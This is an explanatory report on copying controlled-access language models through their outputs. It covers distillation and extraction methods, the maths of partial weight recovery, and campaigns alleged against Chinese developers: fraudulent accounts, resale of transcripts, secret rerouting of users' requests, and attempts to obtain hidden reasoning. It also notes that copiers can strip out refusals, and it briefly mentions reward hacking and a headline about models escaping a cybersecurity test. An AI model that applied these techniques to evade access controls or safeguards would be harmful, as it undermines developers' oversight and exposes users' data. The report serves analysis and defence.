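# Copying AI models through their answers: what developers lose, and what it means for controlled access

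## Controlled access and the ways a model can be copied

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it as they like. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others offer controlled access, which means they keep the weights on servers they control and sell only what the model writes. A customer sends text through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), and the developer runs the model and sends back the answer.

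Controlled access lets a developer inspect each request, withhold an answer, replace the model with a safer version or close an account. Publishing the weights gives up these controls. Even under controlled access, though, the answers leave the developer's servers, and they are useful for training other models. US developers have accused several Chinese companies of training on such answers at scale since 2024. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that Moonshot AI, one of the accused, has denied developing its models this way, and that the allegations rest on company statements and anonymous sources, not court findings.

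### Three layers of control

Refusal training trains the model itself to decline harmful requests. Its effects are stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned, so anyone who has the weights also has those effects and can try to remove them with further training.

Deployment safeguards are not in the model's weights but in the software around the model on the developer's servers. Classifiers, which are usually smaller models trained to sort text, screen what customers send and what the model writes. The safeguards also include monitoring for patterns across many requests and accounts, identity checks, and account bans. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* distinguishes between a model refusing to help with a cyberattack and safeguards blocking that help. The two can look much the same to a customer, although only the refusal is a property of the model.

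The remaining layer of control is a set of rules about who may be a customer, and for what. Some are regional. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) states that the company does not sell access to its Claude models in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Others concern customers' identity. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Developers may also offer different models to different groups of customers. Conger, in *Autonomous Threat*, reports that Anthropic gave its cybersecurity model Mythos to only a small group of organisations in April 2026, so that they could prepare their defences, and that OpenAI and Google later also started with small groups for their own cybersecurity models. Anthropic offered the wider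 public Fable 5, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong* describes as modified to be less effective at hacking. Developers do not always set these rules themselves. The same article reports that the Trump administration restricted access to both Mythos and Fable 5 in June.

Access tiers exist because some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they can be used for both protection and harm. A model that finds software flaws can help an owner repair them or an intruder exploit them, and both may word their requests the same way. Refusal training therefore can't easily block attackers without also blocking defenders. Developers can better distinguish the two by checking who is asking and monitoring what they do over time. For the capabilities that worry developers most, much of the protection therefore comes from controls outside the model.

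### Four events that share the name of copying

News reports and company statements use "stealing", "copying" and "distilling" rather loosely, so it helps to ask what the copier ends up with in each case.

| Event | What the copier ends up holding |
|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | The model itself, complete with its refusal training, to run and alter at will |
| Recovery of part of the weights through queries | A fragment of the model that cannot answer questions on its own |
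| Distillation by permission | A separate model, usually smaller, under terms set by the original's developer |
| Unauthorised distillation | A separate model under the copier's own control, and the collected answers |

Stealing a model's weights requires a break-in or a disloyal employee. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* (July 2025) lists measures that guard against this, such as offline systems for proprietary technology, fingerprint scans at office doors, and a network that blocks unapproved outside connections. None of these measures hinders a customer who pays for answers and keeps them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) therefore counts industrial espionage and adversarial distillation as separate strategies.

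Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described it as prompting a model for outputs that can serve as training data for a different one. It doesn't require access to the teacher's weights. The student has its own weights and often differs from the teacher in size and design.

Distillation is routine when the developer permits it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives two standard uses: making smaller, more efficient versions of a flagship model, and adapting a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its premium image generator into smaller open-weight versions. In *OpenAI Seems Concerned That DeepSeek Copied Its Work* (January 2025), Sherry reported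 that OpenAI sells distillation as a product, though only for improving small models built for particular tasks, and that Meta encouraged developers to distil its open-weight Llama models.

Distillation is the same technique with or without permission. It is unauthorised when it breaks the terms set by the teacher model's developer, and companies also call this adversarial or illicit distillation. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI's agreement generally bars customers from using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions. Toner describes what the US companies alleged as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

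Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by one of the builders of the Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, disputes so clear a line and calls distillation from closed services a long-standing grey area. According to the article, Olmo itself draws on a mix of open and closed models, and Elon Musk's company xAI turned out to have been distilling from OpenAI. This is a fair objection to calling distillation theft and to treating it as peculiar to Chinese companies. But it does not change what the copier ends up with, which is what matters for safety.

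Obtaining a model's hidden reasoning falls somewhere between theft and ordinary use. Many recent models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer, and developers often hide it or show only a summary. OpenAI calls its models' hidden traces protected reasoning, and considers them especially valuable for training because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* relays the company's account of attempts in July 2026 to obtain these traces. By that account, the operators sent requests to the service without breaking encryption or compromising a database, and may not have succeeded. Even complete success would have given them only text and not the model's weights.

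### From compression to extraction

Distillation began as a way for developers to shrink their own models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version. Averaging the predictions of many models, or training one very large model, gives better results, but the resulting system is too slow and costly to serve to many users. Hinton and his colleagues proposed training the large system first, then teaching a small model to imitate its predictions.

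This followed from a change in how they thought about a model's knowledge. They argued that people tend to identify that knowledge with the weights, which makes it hard to see how it could move into a network of a different shape. They suggested thinking of it instead as a "learned mapping from input vectors to output vectors", meaning the way the model responds to its inputs. On a standard test of recognising handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller one 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's predictions, it made 74. They then removed every image of a 3 from the examples used for this imitation. After they corrected a single setting that made the smaller network answer "3" too rarely, it still recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test. The large network's graded predictions for other digits, such as how much a particular 8 resembled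 a 3, had carried enough information for the smaller network to learn a digit missing from its examples.

When Hinton and colleagues used distillation, they owned both the teacher and student models and could read the teacher's full table of probabilities. The technique has since spread to teachers that belong to someone else and return only text. Anthropic complains of its misuse but still calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method".

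Copying against the owner's wishes has a separate origin, in computer security. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that let customers train small predictive models and charge others for using them. They defined a model extraction attack as one in which an adversary who can only send queries tries to learn a model that closely approximates, or even matches, the target. For simple models this came down to school algebra. A logistic regression takes *d* input numbers **x** and returns a confidence

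*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w**·**x** + β)),

where the *d* numbers in **w** and the single number β are everything the model has learned. Rearranging gives ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = **w**·**x** + β, so each answer supplies one linear equation, and *d* + 1 suitable answers are enough to solve for all the unknowns.

Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts to stand in for a victim's. They copied a logistic regression on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML's with 4,013 queries in about 35 minutes. Each copy agreed with its original on every input they tested. Withholding confidence values and returning only the predicted label slowed copying but did not prevent it. Some kinds of model took up to a hundred times as many queries, and the copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of possible inputs.

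Such exact copying did not carry over to large language models, which are far larger and contain components that the equation-solving methods cannot handle. Some researchers settled for recovering part of the weights, while others tried to reproduce the model's behaviour instead, in practice through distillation. The word "extraction" now covers both approaches. It means reproducing all or part of a model's capability from what its service returns, without taking the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights, but treats imitation as a practical threat.

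*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known result on partial recovery. A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its last layer computes these scores by multiplying a short internal list of *h* numbers by a matrix **W**, which has one row for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. In Meta's early LLaMA models, *h* ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 and *l* is 32,000. Because each list of scores is computed from only *h* numbers, the lists can vary in only *h* independent directions, however many an outsider collects. The outsider can count those directions to find *h*, the width of the model, and then use further linear algebra to recover **W**, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

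The team tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. For two older, smaller models, ada and babbage, they recovered the entire last layer for under $20. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. They saw no obvious way to recover more than that one layer and no immediate practical use for it. They also left open whether such attacks threaten a developer more than distillation already does.

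OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that by July 2026 most commercial providers had withdrawn the features the attack needed. Under these tighter conditions, they could still roughly estimate a model's size. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average across 32 open-weight models, and their estimates of the total number of weights were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights, and it recovered none of the weights themselves. Services that still let customers adjust the scores of particular tokens may leak more. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) reconstructed a small model's output layer, again up to a change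 of coordinates, by observing only which tokens the model chose.

*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) argues that even better methods could not, in principle, recover the layers below the last one, because many different sets of weights in those layers produce identical outputs. In a toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one matrix could change without any visible effect. The paper is a short note by an independent researcher and leaves a proof for realistic models open, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the lack of progress past the last layer since 2024. Even if outputs leave the weights largely undetermined, distillation would still work, because a student model only has to answer like its teacher and can do so with quite different weights.

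### What can travel with a copy

Deployment safeguards and customer rules are part of the developer's service. The developer runs the classifiers on its own servers and keeps the list of approved customers, so a student model trained on the answers and run elsewhere has neither. The student's owner may build equivalents, but the collected text doesn't provide them or require anyone to build them. This follows from how the service works and doesn't need an experiment to confirm it.

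Refusal training differs from the other layers, but the companies tend not to separate them in their statements. Anthropic writes that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, then, more cautiously, that they are unlikely to retain them. It reports no measurements for either claim. The Frontier Model Forum makes the more defensible claim that a copier can replicate core capabilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures".

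A student model may or may not inherit its teacher's refusals. If a model's knowledge is its way of responding, as Hinton and colleagues proposed, then its refusals are part of that knowledge, and a student that sees enough of them may learn to refuse too. But a copier who asks only for help with programming will collect few refusals, and can delete those. The student may also have learned to refuse from its own developer's training, before the copying began. Or it could learn to refuse through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no visible connection with the trait. Finding out how these influences combine in a particular student requires testing it.

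## How one model is trained on another model's answers

Distillation differs from ordinary training mainly in that another model, the teacher, writes the examples. The student's developer gathers questions, obtains the teacher's answers, throws out the bad ones and adjusts the student's weights until it tends to write similar answers. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and its weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

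### From prompts to a trained student

The choice of prompts largely determines what the student can learn. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) distinguished imitating a teacher on one task from imitating it across everything it does. For the first, they started with ten trivia questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones with answers. The second required far more varied prompts, so they collected conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

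Collecting the answers can take little work. For *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 prompts from public sets of medical questions to Meditron-7B, a medical model, through an interface that returned only text. They recorded every answer, randomly chose 25,000 prompt-answer pairs for training, and kept the rest to check how closely the student matched its teacher.

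Most developers filter more carefully than that. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes building about 800,000 examples, which it used to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. For each reasoning problem, it sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. It checked responses with fixed rules where it could, for example by comparing them with a known answer or running software tests. For other problems, it used a second DeepSeek model to check responses against the reference answer. It also dropped traces that were hard to read, such as those that mixed languages. *Watermark Basins* (2026) uses a simpler filter that keeps only traces that are complete, do not repeat themselves and end in the known answer. Filters like these give the student better examples than the teacher's average output. They also remove refusals, which don't contain a correct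 answer.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. The student receives a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then changes the weights slightly to make the token the teacher wrote more likely, and moves on to the next token. Jahan and Sun did this with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model on a single GPU (the type of chip used for AI training). They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones.

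Reinforcement learning comes last, if at all. The student writes a group of answers to the same task, and a scoring system gives each answer *i* a reward *r*ᵢ. In DeepSeek's method, training then uses the quantity

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely. The student can therefore arrive at solutions that the teacher never wrote. DeepSeek did not apply this stage to its distilled models, although it expected substantial gains from doing so. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs* (2025) then applied the same method to the smallest of these models, which has 1.5 billion weights, using four GPUs.

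### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

A developer that owns the teacher can read the probability it gives to every possible next token, and can train the student to match the whole set. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) the student's, it is

*D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)),

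summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows fastest when the student gives little probability to tokens the teacher thinks likely.

Most commercial services return only text, so the copier sees only the token *v*\* that the teacher wrote at each position. The copier trains the student to make that token more likely by reducing the loss −ln *q*(*v*\*). The loss for a whole answer is the sum of the losses at each position.

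Suppose there are only three possible tokens, A, B and C:

| Token | Teacher's probability *p* | Student's probability *q* | *p* ln(*p*/*q*) | Loss if the teacher writes this token, −ln *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | 0.693 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 1.609 |

The fourth column adds up to a divergence of about 0.085 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). If the teacher writes A and the copier sees nothing else, the student's loss is about 0.69, which is larger than the divergence because it includes the randomness of the teacher's choice. Over many samples the student's loss averages 0.887, which is 0.085 more than the 0.802 a perfect copy of the teacher would average. Training on enough sampled text therefore has the same goal as matching the probabilities, as *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language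 Models* (2026) also states.

Each example gives the student more information when the copier can see the teacher's full probabilities. Training corrects the student's score for each token in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. With the full probabilities, the corrections for A, B and C are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1. A copier who sees only the token A has to treat it as certain, which gives +0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. If the teacher happens to write C, the corrections are −0.5, −0.3 and +0.8, which lowers A's score when it should rise. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, these corrections average to the ones from the full probabilities. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a single sampled token as giving an unbiased estimate of the divergence, but with added variance.

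Sampled text leaves out the teacher's ranking of the alternatives. The small network of Hinton and colleagues used this kind of information to learn a digit missing from its examples. A student given the teacher's full probabilities can often learn from much less data. Without them, a copier would need about 84 samples of the same token to estimate a teacher probability of 0.7 with a standard error of five percentage points. In practice, nobody asks one question that many times. The student is trained on many different answers in which similar choices recur, so the sampling errors partly cancel. DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens each, or roughly 4.3 billion tokens in all.

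Text can even be better training material than probabilities. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) trained one machine translation student to match the teacher's probabilities word by word, and another on complete translations that the teacher had written, with the ordinary loss. There were too many possible translations to use the teacher's probabilities for all of them, so the second student learned from the single best one that a search could find. In the English–German experiments, that translation held only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability on average. The second student still did better than the first from English to German, and about as well from Thai to English. Owners of a teacher don't always use all of its probabilities either. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), for example, compares only 16 tokens at each position.

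Someone who owns the teacher can also have the student write its own answers and the teacher supply its probabilities at each point in them, so that the student learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. A copier with a fixed set of text can't do this. Piskorz and colleagues tested how much student-written text matters by distilling Llama teachers with 8 billion weights into students with 1 billion, on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text, though student-written text helped on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle. The models were small and the main experiments used full probabilities, but the broad conclusions also held with sampled estimates.

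On tasks that take many steps, plain imitation seems to transfer less of the teacher's ability. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student consults a stronger model in text during training, then learns from its own attempts, which are judged against what those consultations produced. The student reached an average success rate of 59.8% without the stronger model's help, compared with 55.4% for a version that only imitated responses written with that help. Two students trained with the full method also gained between 4.4 and 9.9 points on outside tests of command-line work and software repair. A copier can therefore go beyond simple imitation even when the teacher returns only text.

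### The teacher as grader, task writer and editor

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the answers. A rule can score arithmetic or a program, but no simple rule can determine which of two explanations is more helpful, so developers can use a strong model as a judge.

A model can be trained on another model's judgements as well as its answers, as DeepSeek did with its own models. To build a scorer for helpfulness, it showed its V3 model pairs of answers, asked for a judgement four times with the order shuffled, and kept the pairs whose average scores differed clearly. It then trained a separate scoring model on 66,000 such pairs, and that model could rate new answers during reinforcement learning.

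An outside teacher can fill the same role. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a scorer for reinforcement learning by having it grade answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria). It also says some operations aim to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for a student to practise on. Anthropic infers these purposes from the requests it received, so they are less certain than what DeepSeek has published about its own training.

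A grade is a number and carries much less information than a written answer. But it applies to the student's own work, including mistakes that the teacher would never make and that the teacher's answers would not correct. A known weakness of this method is that the student can learn to score higher without getting better, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that too much training against a preference scorer led to reward hacking, and it used that scorer only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

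Teacher models also prepare and translate training data. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. This gave them 10,750 bilingual examples for training a 72-billion-weight model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family. Researchers at Alibaba had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write material in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

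### Why reasoning traces are worth more than answers

DeepSeek published a sample from its training data in which the answer to a mathematics problem is the number 12. The steps in the trace are to recast the problem as a shortest-path problem, pick a standard method, check an intermediate result that looks too simple, and factorise 289 in two ways before ruling one out. A student model trained on the answer alone would learn to write "12" after this question, while one trained on the trace can learn how to choose a method and how to check it. Each step is also much easier to predict than the answer would be directly from the question.

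Traces also supply far more text per query. DeepSeek's mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens, against 1,400 for its general ones.

Training on traces does not give an advantage on every test. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) trained four student models on a set of questions that require combining several facts. On new questions from the same set, students trained on answers alone did better than students trained on the teacher's original traces. On a different set of questions, all four students did better when trained on the traces. This suggests that traces help most with problems unlike those in the training data, which a copier who wants general ability would care about. On both tests, students did best when trained on traces rewritten to suit the particular student.

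A trace can also be correct but of little use to the student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle to learn from stronger models' traces. It measures the problem by giving a student part of a correct trace and testing whether it can finish the solution. This limits the value of hidden reasoning, but mostly for small students.

### The imitation debate of 2023 and what followed

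In early 2023, several groups trained open-weight models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested such claims by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The results impressed them at first. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

Tests of particular abilities gave different results. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The 13-billion-weight base model scored 20, and training it on the broad collection of conversations lowered its score to 15. The students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. After the largest amount of training, they used lists in 81% of the cases where ChatGPT did, up from 13%, and they sounded just as authoritative. The crowd workers often missed the errors in their answers.

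Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model acquires most of its ability in pre-training, the long first stage of training on large amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to use that ability. A larger base model improved the results, while more imitation data did not. They called broad imitation a false promise, but narrow imitation worked well in their experiment. After the same 13-billion-weight model was trained on the 6,000 trivia questions written by ChatGPT, its score rose from 20 to 27, closing most of the gap with ChatGPT. They noted that they had not tried using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning.

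This table shows results that DeepSeek measured and reported in January 2025. The students are Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples, without applying reinforcement learning to them. The scores are the percentage of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
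|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The 32-billion-weight student came within about seven points of its teacher in mathematics. It also did far better than a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), several other groups then tried to reproduce such students, using mathematics and programming problems with R1's validated traces.

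The base models were stronger than in 2023, the examples contained full reasoning, and DeepSeek had checked many of the answers and used nearly 30 times as much text as the largest 2023 experiment. About three quarters of the examples were mathematics or programming, which is closer to the narrow imitation that worked in 2023 than to the broad imitation that failed. The smallest student's results fit that reading, since it beat GPT-4o by a wide margin in mathematics but fell well short of it in science and programming. None of the tests DeepSeek reported for its students measures recall of facts, where the 2023 models did worst. So the 2025 results overturn the claim that imitation transfers only style, but not the finding that a student learns mainly what its examples cover.

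DeepSeek also had complete traces from its own teacher model. A copier using a service that hides those traces has worse training data, and these scores don't show how much worse its student model would perform.

### What the copier must still supply

The most important ingredient is a capable base model. DeepSeek trained all its student models on the same examples, yet their mathematics scores ranged from 28.9 to 72.6, and among the Qwen models, the larger ones scored higher. A copier can use an existing base model instead of building one. DeepSeek started from open-weight Qwen and Llama models, which had already been through the pre-training that Gudibande and colleagues saw as the main source of ability.

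Training a student model on another model's answers still takes computing power. One GPU was enough for Jahan and Sun's narrow medical student model, but larger students need more, and reinforcement learning adds computation because the student must keep generating new answers. Anthropic says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. It has an interest in this claim because it is arguing for export controls on those chips, but The Straits Times also reports that distillation cannot remove the need for advanced computing power.

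Small engineering decisions can also waste a good set of answers. Piskorz and colleagues found that a higher learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) lowered students' scores on tests of their other abilities by 11 to 14 points, compared with at most 1.3 points at a lower rate. With the standard divergence given above, the lower rate reached about the same accuracy on the target task. The choice of teacher also matters. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a small student improved by 18.7 points on a quality checklist when trained on a reasoning model's article summaries, but by a statistically insignificant 0.6 when trained on the weaker summaries of a non-reasoning model of equal size.

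Imitation also gives the copier no way to surpass the teacher model. DeepSeek called distillation economical and effective, but said further advances might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

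## The extraction campaigns reported since 2024

OpenAI voiced its suspicions of DeepSeek in January 2025, soon after R1 came out. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, raised the matter the same month. More detailed accounts followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs for distillation and had bypassed its access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models. Anthropic gave the largest numbers, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

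The US government then made the same accusation. In a memo of 23 April, covered in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies.

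Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, describes new campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five. The same month, OpenAI published its account of the July attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and said that people associated with Moonshot were central to them.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Period | Scale alleged | Capability sought |
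|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Coding and tool use |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
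| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Reasoning |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Reasoning, grading of answers, cybersecurity |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Coding sessions and conversations, grading of answers |
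| OpenAI, September 2026 | Operators including people associated with Moonshot | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users | Hidden reasoning |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | Since at least late 2024 | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges | Reasoning, coding, tool use, writing and others |

### What the exchange counts measure

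Anthropic's September totals cover periods ranging from two weeks to three months, so they are a poor guide to who copied most intensively. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day (12.1 million in 14 days), while Moonshot, whose total was larger, averaged about 250,000 a day over three months. Alibaba averaged roughly 1.6 million a day over three months, with a peak of nearly 3 million. Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest distillation attack it has measured. Xiaomi averaged only about 20,000 a day. The February totals have no stated period, so it is hard to tell how fast the copying grew. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 to 12.1 million between the two reports, but better detection could account for some of the increase.

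The counts also include uses other than collecting training examples. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June to Zhipu, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already distilled. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and research new model designs, but does not say whether the 151 million exchanges include that work. The totals are therefore best read as traffic that Anthropic attributes to each company. The number of usable training examples could be much smaller, although DeepSeek needed only about 800,000 examples for the R1 student models it described in 2025. The actual traffic could also be larger than the totals, because Anthropic can count only what it detected.

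OpenAI's much smaller figure of 16,000 counts only requests that matched one pattern for extracting hidden reasoning, most of them sent in two bursts on 24 and 25 July. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not say which models the operators targeted or how many of the 4,000 users had links to Moonshot, and that OpenAI was not sure all the operators belonged to one group.

In several campaigns, the copier wanted agentic skills, meaning the ability to carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. According to Anthropic's February statement, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu reportedly tried to copy cybersecurity skills, mainly from another US company's leading model, and used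 Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. It had tried Anthropic's Fable first and given up. Anthropic says some campaigns also recovered reasoning that Claude normally hides from customers.

### Resold transcripts and rerouted users

The accused companies generally got around Anthropic's regional rules by using resellers known as transfer stations, which open accounts in bulk under false identities. Some resellers also save their customers' conversations, which they can then sell to companies that want training data.

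Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. The conversations came from people who had used Claude through other companies' applications or routing services, which logged the exchanges and sold them. A developer that buys data this way may never query Claude itself, so it may have no account for Anthropic to close. MiniMax allegedly set up its own reselling service through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic takes this as evidence that MiniMax created the service to harvest exchanges. That inference is reasonable, but a reseller could also offer only those models because its customers cannot buy them directly.

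Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek selected requests from people who were using its models through certain outside programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

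This gives the copier questions from people doing real work, which are more varied than its staff could easily invent. Customers also get a better answer than the copier's own model might have given, and may think that model wrote it.

Xiaomi allegedly answered customers with its own MiMo models, saved the conversations and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract foreign programmers whose sessions it could use. Most of the replaying began as the extended trial was ending. That timing fits the suspicion, but companies often launch products with free trials.

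In all three cases, people's data reached a company they had not chosen to deal with. The requests from Xiaomi's customers contained names, contact details and corporate data belonging to hundreds of people, in at least a dozen languages. Many of these requests came through routing services popular in the United States and Europe, although Anthropic has no indication that they exposed Americans' data.

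Some of the other examples are more sensitive. One user of Moonshot's Kimi, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records included video from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working login credentials from several major Chinese companies. The requests DeepSeek relayed included credentials for a Russian government database and work on a police system that used citizens' national identity numbers to compare their movements with police records.

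Anthropic says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers about the rerouting. But it also writes that the engineer had no way of knowing, and that the practices probably breach privacy laws and the companies' own terms. Its examples show that Anthropic learned enough from the requests to describe the people and organisations behind them, so the exposure went beyond automated processing.

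### How the accusers identified the companies

A developer cannot see who runs a fraudulent account, so in February Anthropic based its attributions on network addresses, request metadata (information attached to a request besides its text), infrastructure the accounts shared and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says metadata led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

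Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was running and also compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A coordinated switch on that scale is what you would expect from a company collecting the best available answers, though ordinary customers might also try a new release quickly.

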